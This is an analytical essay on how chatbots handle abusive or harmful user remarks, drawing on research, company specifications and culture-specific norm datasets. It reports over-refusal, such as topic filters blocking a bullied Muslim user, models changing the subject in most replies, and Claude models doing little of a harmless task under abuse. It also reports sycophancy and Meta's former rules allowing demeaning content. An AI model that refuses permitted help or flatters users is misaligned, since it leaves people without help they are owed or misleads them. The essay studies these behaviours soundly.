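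Critics thought this evasiveness did harm because most of the assistants had female names and voices. UNESCO named its 2019 report, *I'd Blush If I Could*, after one of Siri's replies to a sexist insult. In the report, quoted by the New Statesman (2021), UNESCO objected that assistants "model acceptance and tolerance of sexual harassment and verbal abuse" and recommended programming them to discourage it. Amazon had given Alexa what it called a "disengagement mode", according to Quartz's *Apple and Amazon are under fire for Siri and Alexa’s responses*. When asked sexually explicit questions, Alexa now either declined to respond or said "I'm not sure what outcome you expected." Nearly 8,000 people signed a petition asking for more than this.

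Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, collected 2,441 replies from assistants and chatbots and had 472 crowdworkers rate how appropriate they were, meaning how acceptable they would be as behaviour at work. The main types of reply scored as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reply to the abuse | Mean rating |
|---|---|
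| Polite refusal | 0.480 |
| No answer | 0.445 |
| Joke | 0.429 |
| "I don't know" | 0.429 |
| Telling the user off | 0.423 |
| Changing the subject | 0.414 |
| Playing along | 0.408 |
| Flirting | 0.344 |
| Insulting the user back | 0.341 |

Polite refusal ranked first among both men and women and in every age group, though the scores in the middle are too close to rank. This supports declining openly, as in "That is not something I feel compelled to answer", more than pretending not to understand. The commercial assistants rarely refused politely. Cortana did so 17% of the time and Alexa 2%.

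The reply raters preferred also depended on the type of abuse. After sexual demands, they slightly preferred a vague answer such as "I'm still figuring that out" to a polite refusal. Telling the user off got its highest ranking, third, after insults. People over 45 rated jokes lowest of all, although the age comparisons rest on only 190 raters.

These raters were onlookers applying workplace standards, and Cercas Curry and Rieser say the real test is whether abusive users stop. Paranjape and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, ran something close to that test with a chatbot that talked to members of the public. They counted how often users who had said something offensive did so again in the same conversation. Users reoffended less when the chatbot politely avoided the remark, used their name and immediately raised a new topic than when it responded with empathy or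 confrontation. Using the name backfired when the chatbot asked why the user had made the remark, perhaps because it prompted people to defend themselves.

This is the best evidence for changing the subject, though it covers only abuse of the chatbot. Users may also reoffend less because the new topic distracted them, and Dinan and colleagues warn against treating a low rate of repeat offences as proof that a reply was adequate. In an experiment by Chin and colleagues, summarised by Xu and colleagues, people found an apologetic, emotional chatbot more enjoyable than an evasive one or one that hit back. However, the participants were told to abuse the chatbot, and it is not clear that making a chatbot pleasant to abuse is a success.

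### Leaving the conversation

A chatbot can also decline by ending the conversation. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability in August 2025. Goa (2026) reports in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* that the company described it as a last resort for when repeated refusals and attempts to redirect the user had failed. Claude is not supposed to end the conversation if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or someone else. Anthropic hasn't published figures on how often Claude ends conversations.

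The company later turned this into a rule for users. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, announced the rule, which took effect on 12 November and bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the rule applies only when users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", and it exempts ordinary frustration and dark creative themes. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, says the main penalty is ending the conversation. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also allows the company to warn, restrict or suspend people who break any of its rules.

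Ending the conversation can't be mistaken for agreement, as changing the subject can. But it is hardly neutral, because a chatbot that leaves over a user's cruelty is applying a norm and imposing a penalty. It also has to judge whether the cruelty had a purpose, so it still risks misreading the user, which holding back was supposed to avoid.

Anthropic presented the original feature as part of its work on "potential model welfare", the possibility that how people treat a model matters for the model's own sake. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejects that reasoning. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), he writes that AIs don't feel or suffer, and that a system trained to believe it might be conscious and have rights may be impossible to control. He published the essay three weeks before Anthropic announced the rule, and in it he criticizes how the company trains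 Claude, not the act of ending a chat. By December he had added that Microsoft would not adopt comparable welfare measures, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control*.

Someone who agrees with Suleyman can still want chatbots to leave abusive conversations. Cercas Curry and Rieser assumed that the assistants they tested had no welfare to protect. They wanted to discourage harassment because the habits people form with machines may carry over to how they treat other people. The evidence they cite for this is indirect and includes research on violent video games, but a company could adopt the rule for that reason without telling a model that it may be conscious. Suleyman's argument about control would then give little reason to oppose the rule.

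Some other companies' models also announce that they are leaving. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, gave eight models harmless tasks in English and Chinese, such as fixing code or planning something, while a scripted user went from politeness to sustained abuse over five messages. By the last message, Gemini 3.1 Pro declared the conversation over, with no offer to resume, in 50% of cases, compared with 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 27% for Qwen3 Max and 21% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and the two Claude models never did this. Gemini typically wrote something like "Understood. I will leave the conversation here" and never mentioned the abuse, so a user could easily miss the reason. These messages didn't lock the chat, as Anthropic's feature does.

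### Blocking by topic

A developer who wants to avoid controversy can block whole subjects, which is simpler than judging each remark. Microsoft did this with Zo, the chatbot it launched after users taught its predecessor, Tay, to post racist messages. In a 2018 test, the journalist Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin wrote that she sometimes got bullied, and Zo sympathised and asked what had happened. When she wrote that she sometimes got bullied for being Muslim, Zo said it had no interest in discussing religion.

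The second message differs from the first only in saying who the victim is. A topic filter detects a subject, not an attitude towards it. Xu and colleagues trained theirs to recognise religion using threads from Reddit's religious communities, where believers, critics and people asking for help all use the same vocabulary. It would therefore tend to block both bigots and the people they target.

Blocking controversial topics mainly harms minorities, because people whose identity is such a topic can't easily talk about their lives without naming it. A gay man whose brother won't speak to him, for example, may have to mention a blocked subject to explain the quarrel. Kim and colleagues call the result social exclusion. This exclusion also undermines the argument from scale. Reticence was meant to keep public debate open, but blocking a topic closes part of that debate to the people with the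 most at stake.

### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal is researchers' term for when a model declines a harmless request. They usually measure it by giving the model safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process, and counting how many it refuses. XSTest, a well-known test of this kind, also includes unsafe requests. Without these, a model that refuses nothing would get a perfect score.

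Canned replies did badly by this sort of measure. Xu and colleagues tried training the chatbot itself to change the subject, so that it would not need a separate filter. Their filter had flagged about 30% of the Reddit training examples, but one version of the chatbot changed the subject in 66% of its replies to Reddit threads. Another version, trained to do this from the start, did so in 97%. Both did so less than 1% of the time with friendly small talk, so a developer who tested only on small talk would have missed the problem.

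Tests built from requests reveal little about how chatbots respond to harmful remarks, since a remark may not include a task to refuse. Guey and colleagues came closer by studying conversations in which users combined a harmless task with insults. Under sustained abuse, Grok 4.5 still did some relevant work in 92% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 79%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 17% and Claude Fable 5 in 15%. The Claude models' replies always included an offer to help, so a test that counted only explicit withdrawals would have found none. Whether doing so little work is over-refusal depends on whether an abusive user is still owed an answer, which a count of refusals can't settle.

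### From refusing to safe completions

OpenAI moved away from all-or-nothing refusals in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 with a training method it calls safe completions. It had trained its earlier models to either answer in full or refuse, depending on the apparent intent of the request. The new method instead scores replies during training on whether they are useful and stay within the safety policy, and serious breaches lower the score more than slight ones. Someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework may be planning a display or a bomb. The model can explain the general principles and safety standards but leave out the exact figures, so it no longer has to guess the person's intent.

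Zheng and colleagues tested nine leading models in 2025 and found that they rarely gave partial answers of this kind without prompting, although participants in the study preferred these answers to outright refusals. The reward models that developers use to score replies during training also undervalued them.

Part of the method also applies to remarks. If a chatbot considers the effects of its reply rather than the user's character, it can answer the overdose confession without knowing whether the user walked away from a stranger or revived a friend. In either case, it can say that an unconscious person needs an ambulance and that naloxone reverses opioid overdoses, without reproaching anyone or changing the subject.

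But safe completions mainly determine how much dangerous detail a model gives, and a user who makes a remark isn't asking for any. The reply "You did nothing wrong. It wasn't your problem" contains nothing that could help anyone cause harm. A model trained this way will avoid that reply only if endorsing the user's silence is a harm under the safety policy, or if the people scoring usefulness think the user needed to hear something else.

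## The view that a chatbot should engage on the user's own terms

People who hold this view want a chatbot to engage with a harmful remark by asking what happened, listening, supplying facts and helping with whatever the user wants to do next. They think it should keep its moral verdict to itself unless the user asks for one. If a user says, "I saw someone overdose and didn't tell anyone", the chatbot might reply, "That sounds hard to carry around. What happened?" OpenAI and Anthropic both include much of this view in the documents that describe how their models should behave, though both companies set limits on it.

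### Why listen without judging

The argument from autonomy is that adults are entitled to run their own lives and form their own opinions. In the Model Spec dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity" and forbids the model to steer users towards its own agenda. The model's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". In its March 2026 post about the Spec, OpenAI says it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because that would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

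The argument from autonomy proves less than its supporters need. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defence of leaving adults alone, opposes forcing people to act for their own good but accepts reasoning or pleading with them. A man whose friend tells him he treated his sister badly can still do as he likes, and the friend shows him a kind of respect by assuming that he responds to reasons. Respect for autonomy rules out manipulation and probably nagging, but not obviously one honest criticism. Defenders therefore need another reason why criticism from a chatbot is worse than criticism from a friend, such as the chatbot's lack of standing or its enormous audience.

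A better argument, at least for some remarks, is that people need somewhere to voice ugly thoughts. A new mother may want to say that she regrets having the baby, or a carer that he wishes his father would hurry up and die. Neither plans to hurt anyone, and telling their families could do lasting damage. If a chatbot answers with a rule of thumb about loving one's relatives, the user learns to keep quiet and misses the chance to find out that the thought is common, or that exhaustion or illness may be behind it.

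The same argument is weaker for anger. In *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002), the psychologist Brad Bushman found that insulted participants who hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them ended up angrier than those who sat quietly. Typing to a chatbot is not the same as hitting a bag, but the result is a reason to doubt that rehearsing a grievance does someone good. A chatbot that listens also has to ask questions that help the user move past the grievance.

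Client-centred therapy, which the American psychologist Carl Rogers developed in the 1940s and 1950s, is the best-known attempt to engage with people on their own terms. Rogers argued in 1957 that clients change when a therapist accepts them unconditionally, understands their point of view, and is genuine with them rather than putting on a professional front. The therapist mostly avoids advice and reproach. Rogers thought that people who feel judged defend themselves, while people who feel accepted are able to examine what they have done. If he was right, a listener who withholds judgement may do more to improve someone's conduct than one who objects. His followers would then share Kim and colleagues' goal but disagree about how to reach it.

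It is unclear how much of this applies to chatbots. The best-known script for ELIZA, the chatbot that inspired the term "yea-sayer effect", imitated a Rogerian therapist by turning users' statements into questions. The outward technique is simple to copy but can easily become agreement. Genuineness is harder to copy, since it isn't clear what it would mean for a language model to accept someone sincerely. Rogers's clients also usually came to therapy because they wanted something in their lives to change, whereas a chatbot user may only want an ally.

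### Sympathy without endorsement

The view depends on a chatbot being able to withhold judgement without endorsing what the user said or did. OpenAI's 2025 Spec shows how this might work with several pairs of good and bad replies. When a user says "I hate my coworker. He types so slow", the good reply is that this sounds frustrating. The bad reply is a sarcastic joke about how exhausting it must be for the man to remember where the keys are.

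In another pair of replies, a user has cheated on his girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive him. In the good reply, the chatbot sympathises, admits that nobody can predict her answer and offers to talk about rebuilding trust. In the bad reply, it says, "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry. Everyone makes mistakes." OpenAI treats this as a white lie and doesn't allow its model to tell one, even to comfort someone. A third user wants to stop talking to friends because they never understand. In the good reply, the chatbot asks whether the user has told these friends about feeling misunderstood. In the bad reply, it agrees that people let you down and suggests relying on the chatbot instead.

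The good replies take the user's feeling seriously without accepting that the coworker is contemptible, that the girlfriend is bound to come round, or that the friends don't care. None of them needs to include a moral judgement. But a user who hears "that sounds frustrating" after every complaint may well conclude that the chatbot agrees. Models also go from sympathising with users to endorsing what they say. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance on relationships, according to a passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog.

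### OpenAI's rules in October 2025

Users and developers can override some of the Spec's defaults only by saying so explicitly, while context alone can override others, called guidelines. Most of the rules about moral tone are defaults, so the Spec allows a developer to use the same model for a chatbot that scolds users.

For *hateful remarks*, the only hard rule is that the model itself must not produce slurs or other content that demeans a protected group. Several other rules determine how it should answer a user's own prejudice. The model describes the laws, norms and cultural perspectives on contested moral questions such as euthanasia without taking a side, but it says clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. It may also explain that a theory has no factual support, but it shouldn't issue a blanket condemnation or try to persuade. If a user claimed that one race was less intelligent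 than another, the model could therefore say that the evidence doesn't support this, but it wouldn't call the user a racist.

OpenAI goes further when someone seems drawn to violent extremism. The model should tell a user considering joining ISIS that it is a terrorist organisation responsible for serious human rights abuses, and should discourage him without lecturing. This is sensible, but OpenAI clearly wants the model to change that user's mind, which is hard to reconcile with its statement elsewhere in the Spec that the model's intention is "never to persuade the user".

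For *false remarks*, OpenAI gives the example of a user who assumes the Earth is flat. The model mentions the scientific consensus and asks why the user brought it up. If the user is curious, it explains how a ship's hull disappears over the horizon before its masts. If the user just insists, it replies, "Scientific consensus says otherwise, but I'm not here to persuade you!" In effect, the model corrects the user once and then drops the matter unless the user wants to go on. OpenAI's example of a bad reply opens with an apology and a refusal to endorse the claim.

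*Self-justifying remarks* fall under two rules. The model may empathise with the reasons for a user's opinion, but it shouldn't change its own position to match. It should also point out, briefly and respectfully, when the conversation may conflict with the user's long-term goals, and then accept whatever the user decides. By default, it assumes that those goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking. This assumption is important because it lets a chatbot question someone's excuses by appealing to that person's own wish to be better rather than to an outside norm, but some users have no such wish, at least about the subject being discussed.

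A chatbot can be too reluctant to judge. One user asks whether it is bad that they take fentanyl twice a week. In the good reply, the chatbot explains the risk of overdose and suggests a doctor or a support group, while in the bad one it says that it cannot in good conscience endorse this. The good reply is kinder and more informative, but it doesn't answer the user's yes-or-no question.

OpenAI also rejects changing the subject because, it says, refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Kim and colleagues make a similar claim about deflection, but they conclude that a chatbot should object, while OpenAI concludes only that it should discuss the topic.

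### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version of the Spec in May 2024, already listed respect for social norms and the law as a way for the model to reflect well on the company. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* reproduces that version's defaults. They included "discourage hate" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which a model would have struggled to follow together when talking to a hateful user.

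The version of 29 October 2026 gives norms a different purpose by placing them under the value of care, which Newsroom America summarises as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. The value of human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Each value comes with a new default, and the two can conflict. If a user boasts about humiliating a waiter, the model has a reason to object because he broke a social norm, but also a reason to respect his agency and let him draw his own conclusion.

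For self-justifying remarks, the most important addition is a passage about reflection, which *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. But it also tells the model to consider how the user might react to an overlooked consequence or a chance to think for longer. Someone about to send an angry email might regret it. The model can raise this, but it mustn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made. The 2025 version already let the model mention a conflict with the user's long-term goals, so the addition mostly strengthens that permission and explains its limits.

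The rule for false remarks has changed less, and objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. Users can ask for a one-sided answer, but the model shouldn't give one merely to please them. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) connects this to growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users.

The response to hateful remarks may depend more on what OpenAI removed. Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions, reports that the company cut material on kindness and the separate sections headed "Love humanity" and "Be curious", though traces remain. OpenAI described this as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity was never a matter of style. The 2025 "Love humanity" section was fairly thin, with an example in which the model agrees that a user should be nice to a friend. Still, it gave the model a reason to care about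 people whom a user despises. A default of following "relevant" norms is a poor substitute when the user's own circle approves of the prejudice.

Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have "overdetermined" answers, meaning that several principles lead to the same reply. In the 2025 version, for example, safety, law and honesty are all reasons to discourage the would-be ISIS recruit, so a model can't learn from the example which principle should take priority when they conflict. The waiter would have made a better example. Guidance on such conflicts matters more now because OpenAI wants its models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address.

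### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published its current approach in January 2026 in a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts this document's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. However, the two companies take similar positions on unasked-for moral judgement. Anthropic says the familiar failings of an over-cautious model include lecturing or moralising when nobody asked and assuming bad intent on thin evidence.

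The constitution sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people keep with their friends. Claude shouldn't tell white lies or flatter, and Anthropic wants it to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude can choose what to emphasise and put things compassionately, but it shouldn't mislead the user or be deliberately vague. It generally doesn't share its opinions on questions such as abortion, where informed people disagree because their values differ. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly, even if this is unwelcome. Anthropic's example, like OpenAI's, is the shape of the Earth.

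Anthropic wants Claude to care about the people its actions affect as well as the people it talks to, and to respect users' autonomy only in decisions within their own purview. But it distinguishes harm that Claude causes from harm that Claude could prevent by stepping in uninvited, and it says Claude's role should place many limits on stepping in. Care for a third party therefore gives Claude a firm reason not to help a user hurt someone and a much weaker reason to speak up for that person unprompted.

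### Meta's unpublished rules

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their documents, so anyone can criticize them, but Meta's was internal. In August 2025, Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, a document of more than 200 pages that told Meta's staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could acceptably say. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. The document prohibited hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics. Under this exception, a chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The document also allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, called the passages about children a mistake and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

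The authors noted that the standards described acceptable replies, not necessarily ideal ones. Even so, these rules gave users what they wanted at the expense of people who weren't in the conversation or, in the children's case, were too young to set its terms. Publishing rules doesn't guarantee good norms, but this exception is very unlikely to have lasted a week if the public had been able to read it.

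### One remark under the published documents

Suppose a user writes, "I read my wife's messages and she deserves it." He hasn't asked for anything. He reports a breach of privacy, justifies it and judges someone who can't answer. "It" may mean having her messages read or something worse that he has in mind. Here are four possible replies.

- "You had every right to look. She brought this on herself."
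- "Reading your wife's messages is a serious violation of her privacy, and I can't condone it."
- "It sounds as though you found something that hurt. What happened?"
- "It sounds as though you found something that hurt. She'd probably feel betrayed that you looked, though. What do you mean by 'she deserves it'?"

OpenAI's rule against sycophancy and Anthropic's rule against flattery both forbid the first reply, because it takes the user's side on almost no information. Both companies also discourage the second reply, which sounds much like the apologetic refusals that OpenAI marks as bad. It is accurate about privacy, but it ends the conversation before it is clear what the user means.

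The documents don't settle the choice between the third and fourth, and a model could follow any of them faithfully without ever mentioning the wife's side. OpenAI's 2025 rules slightly favour the third, since the model should assume good intentions and avoid judging, although it could mention the wife's likely reaction if the user seemed to want to save the marriage. The 2026 version gives more support to the fourth, because the wife is one of the people affected, most couples would recognise a norm against secretly reading each other's messages, and her reaction is a consequence the user may have overlooked. Anthropic's constitution permits either, because it says Claude should both care about her and be sparing with uninvited moral comment.

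All of them give the model a reason to find out what the user means by "deserves it." If the user is planning to hurt her, rules about danger take priority over rules about tone.

### The person outside the conversation

This view is hardest to defend when a user talks about reading his wife's messages. Autonomy gives him authority over his own life, which doesn't include her messages. She didn't agree to the terms of the conversation, can't correct his account of her, and may never learn that the conversation took place.

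OpenAI's 2025 Spec has an uncomfortable example of the same problem. A user says he likes to taunt a boy at school for being gay and has run out of ideas. In the approved reply, the chatbot declines to write taunts about someone's identity and offers to think of ways to get laughs without putting anyone down. This keeps the chatbot from joining in, and a bully might take up the offer. But the chatbot never mentions the boy or suggests that the user should stop, so the reply does very little to protect the boy from further taunting.

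Defenders of the view can answer that a chatbot hears only one side. The husband may be jealous and controlling, or he may have been looking for evidence of threats against him. The chatbot has as little basis for judging him as for judging his wife. This is a good reason to ask before judging, but it doesn't apply to the school bully, who has already supplied the relevant facts.

Their better answer is that a chatbot can raise the absent person's perspective without judging the user. It can ask, "What do you think she'd say if she knew?" or "How does he react when you do that?" A counsellor might ask the same thing, and the user still has to answer. But such a question isn't neutral, because it relies on the norm that her feelings count, whatever her husband thinks she deserves, and it steers the conversation accordingly. Kim and colleagues also recommend starting with questions, so the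 two views differ here mainly over what the chatbot should do when the user replies, "I don't care what she'd say." Kim and colleagues would have it explain why he should. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, at least, it would state the concern once and then respect his decision.

Defenders can add that a man who feels scolded will close the app, which doesn't help his wife. This prediction about how people react to criticism may be true, but it supports listening only if listening doesn't make things worse. If a sympathetic conversation leaves him more convinced that she deserves it, she would have been better off if he had closed the app.

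## The view that the rules should differ by culture and setting

People who hold the fourth view think that whether a chatbot should object, hold back or listen depends on its purpose, where the conversation happens and which community the user belongs to. They think the first three views are wrong to propose one way of answering everybody.

### Why one set of rules might not fit everywhere

A teacher who hears a pupil say "girls can't do maths" should probably object, but an editor who finds the same line in a villain's dialogue shouldn't. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, apply this idea to three kinds of conversation. Scientific conversation aims at knowledge, so its norms favour evidence. Public political conversation has to let people who disagree cooperate, so civility is especially important. Storytelling needs freedom to surprise, and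 rules of public civility suit it poorly when the user is alone with the chatbot. The remark about girls is therefore a claim to test when made to a science tutor, an insult to other readers in a public forum, and possibly a useful line in a story app. Real conversations often mix these kinds, as political satire does. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider only English-language norms.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, imagine one model behind two apps, one for technical support and one for comedy writing. People who open the comedy app accept jokes that would be out of place in the support app. A single standard for both would be a "lowest common denominator" meant to suit every audience but satisfying none, which they think is partly why chatbots so often sound like corporate helplines.

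They also doubt that moral disagreement would disappear if everyone thought for longer. Following the philosopher Michael Walzer, they argue that people learn a complete and detailed morality from their own culture and can't easily tell which parts of it other cultures share. Someone brought up never to contradict an elder in public may feel as guilty about doing so as about lying. If so, a chatbot that follows only the norms all cultures share will have little to say about much of what users feel guilty about.

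Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think an AI system should meet the standards of its social role. For a general assistant, that means respecting the user's values and autonomy but also other people's. A good assistant might talk an angry user out of hurting someone, and might refuse to help with the harm. They also think everyone with a stake should help negotiate these standards. The wife whose husband read her messages would then have a say in how chatbots answer husbands, even if she never used a chatbot.

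The argument for varying the rules is stronger for a chatbot's role than for a user's culture. People choose an app and can usually tell what it is for, but they don't choose the culture they grow up in, and many disagree with theirs. A developer can also tell a chatbot its role, while the chatbot will often have to guess a user's culture.

### Ways to vary the rules

The simplest method is to change the rules that the model receives at run time, as Kim and colleagues did with GPT-3. Leibo and colleagues imagine a tree of such changes, in which one company supplies a base model and others adapt it, so that a comedy app for a religiously conservative country can differ from one for a secular country. Written rules are easy to change and inspect, but they are less good at detail, because people can't put into words much of what they know about conduct, such as how close to stand to a stranger.

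Another method is to give the model the user's country or setting and have it work out which norms apply. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) collects 155,000 norms for this kind of reasoning. Workers received a behaviour and a place, then described circumstances in which people there would expect the behaviour, tolerate it or consider it inappropriate. The circumstances include a person's role, age and religion, the time of day and the country. Adding one detail can reverse the answer. A waiter may drink soda, and people may usually drink soda while they work, but a waiter shouldn't drink soda while serving. A rule of thumb such as "You should look out for others" doesn't account for such exceptions.

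NormBank is less reliable about countries than its labels suggest, because all its workers lived in the United States. One worker marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, but another, who apparently didn't know the custom, marked it as unexpected. Other people who checked a sample of the entries judged only 55% fully correct. Ziems and colleagues also require users to confirm that the data is not for advice, since it records what people expect and not what anyone ought to do. This restriction is awkward for a prosocial chatbot, which often gives advice.

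A dataset about one country can draw on people who know that country. Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2024), in *Can I introduce my boyfriend to my grandmother?*, used a language model to draft Iranian norms. Native Farsi speakers then corrected the drafts, removed some and added others. Three Iranian students living abroad labelled the resulting 1,699 norms as expected, normal or taboo. In the dataset, singing loudly and dancing in a bazaar is normal for a man but taboo for a woman, and going out without full hijab is also taboo for a woman. The students agreed far more often about what was taboo (76%) than about what was normal (38%).

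But three students can't show how many Iranians support a taboo. In 2022, crowds across Iran protested against the compulsory hijab, and a "taboo" label hides that dispute. A chatbot that relied on the label would take one side while appearing only to report local custom.

Saffari and colleagues found that naming Iran in the prompt improved the models' results a little. GPT-4o's score, out of 1, rose from 0.577 to 0.609 with the norms in English, but only from 0.570 to 0.581 with the norms in Farsi. GPT-4o also scored lower on norms specific to Iran than on general ones. Newer models probably have better information about norms, but that doesn't help determine whether a model should enforce them.

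A chatbot can avoid guessing by offering several reasonable views. Leibo and colleagues describe a version called Overton plurality, after the "Overton window" of opinions that a society finds acceptable. If a user asked whether it was wrong to report a cousin for benefit fraud, the chatbot would explain why some people put family first and others don't. This suits users who want to think a question through but is less suitable for someone in distress. Somebody also still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include.

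### Letting the public choose

The remaining method is to ask people which rules they want. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, and Huang, Siddarth and colleagues described the results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the country's mix of ages, genders, incomes and regions, proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals.

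The organisers used Polis, a platform that sorts voters into groups by how they vote and then looks for statements that every group supports. With two groups, it scores a statement *s* roughly as

score(s) = P₁(agree with s) × P₂(agree with s),

where P₁ and P₂ are the chances that a member of each group agrees. Suppose 95% of one group and 50% of the other support a rule. If the groups are equal in size, that is 72.5% of all voters, but the score is only 0.475. A rule with 70% support in both groups has fewer supporters overall and scores higher, at 0.49. The method therefore protects a minority from rules it dislikes, as long as the minority is distinct enough for the software to find.

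About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It was divided over whether a chatbot should put the common good above individual rights, so its constitution included neither side's statement. Cultures are supposed to differ most on questions like this one, but the disagreement here was within one country.

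Anthropic trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in nine categories and did about as well on language, maths and helpfulness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe them positively where the other model refused. The lasting change to Anthropic's products was small. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle about respecting disability rights that came from this research.

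In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from around the world to rank alternative replies to prompts on which people were likely to disagree, and to explain their choices (*Collective alignment*, August 2025). It then had a model rank the same replies by how well they followed the Model Spec. The two rankings mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI drafted amendments to the Spec, adopting some and holding back others. For example, participants were more willing than OpenAI to allow political content tailored to the user, but the company kept its restriction because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.

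The two exercises gave the public different amounts of power. Anthropic's participants wrote the rules and a formula helped select among them, though only for an experimental model. OpenAI's participants commented on a real policy, but the company decided which comments to act on. Neither exercise produced different rules for different places. Consultation can make a single set of rules more legitimate, but the fourth view also requires consulting each community separately and having some way to decide who belongs to it.

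### One remark in two settings

Suppose a user writes, "I contradicted an older man in front of everyone, and I'm ashamed." The man could be the user's uncle at a family dinner in Seoul or a senior professor at a research seminar in Amsterdam. These invented replies show how the methods might differ.

| Method | Family dinner in Seoul | Seminar in Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Rules set by the developer | A family-advice app, told that people should raise disagreements with elders in private: "You could apologise for doing it in public and still explain your point to him alone." | A study app, told to judge claims by evidence: "Questioning claims is what a seminar is for. Were you rude, or just direct?" |
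| Norms inferred from country and setting | "Many people at that table would have felt embarrassed for him." | "Most people there would have expected questions, even blunt ones." |
| Several reasonable views | "Some families would want an apology, and others would be glad you spoke up. What is yours like?" | "Some academics would admire that. Others would have waited until after the talk." |
| Rules chosen by a public | A Korean public might vote for a rule about respecting elders. The American public that asked for impartiality might prefer the reply above. | The same kind of reply as at the dinner, unless the public voted for separate rules for families and seminars. |

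The replies in the second row predict what other people would think and leave the user to decide what to do, while the family-advice app recommends an apology. This difference matters because the user may have been right to speak. If the uncle was urging a pregnant cousin to stop taking her epilepsy medicine, his feelings about being corrected matter very little in Seoul or Amsterdam. The best first reply in both places is probably to ask what the argument was about, but none of the methods guarantees that the chatbot will do so.

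A more modest version of the view keeps the advice the same and varies only how the chatbot words it. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, had people from eight countries choose between replies that carried the same message but differed in, for instance, how proud or humble they sounded. They recruited only three people per country, so the results are weak evidence about any one culture. But an obvious advantage of this approach is that a wrong guess about the user's culture makes the chatbot sound odd without changing its moral advice.

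### Users whom local norms fail

A gay man in a town where nearly everyone condemns homosexuality writes, "I'm seeing a man, and I'm a disgrace to my family." A chatbot that applied the town's norms would agree that he is a disgrace. Hardly anyone who argues for local rules wants that. Leibo and colleagues accept that what a community finds appropriate may be wrong, and give slavery as an example. Tan and colleagues point out that oppressive norms also shape what people want for themselves, so the man's own shame doesn't justify the condemnation.

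Yet a chatbot that ignored local norms could also hurt him. If it assumed that he lived somewhere tolerant, it might encourage him to tell his family, and he could lose his home or, in some countries, his life. He needs a chatbot that can predict how the people around him are likely to react but doesn't share their opinion of him. Collections such as NormBank and the Iranian dataset are better suited to predicting reactions than to giving moral advice, provided their predictions are accurate, because a chatbot can use a norm as a fact about other people without adopting it.

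Leibo and colleagues hope that competition will help, since users can leave apps and communities whose norms they dislike. They concede that leaving can be hard for someone whose relationships are all in one place. The gay man can change chatbots much more easily than he can move to another town, so competition may protect him from an app with hostile norms, if the law where he lives allows one with friendlier norms.

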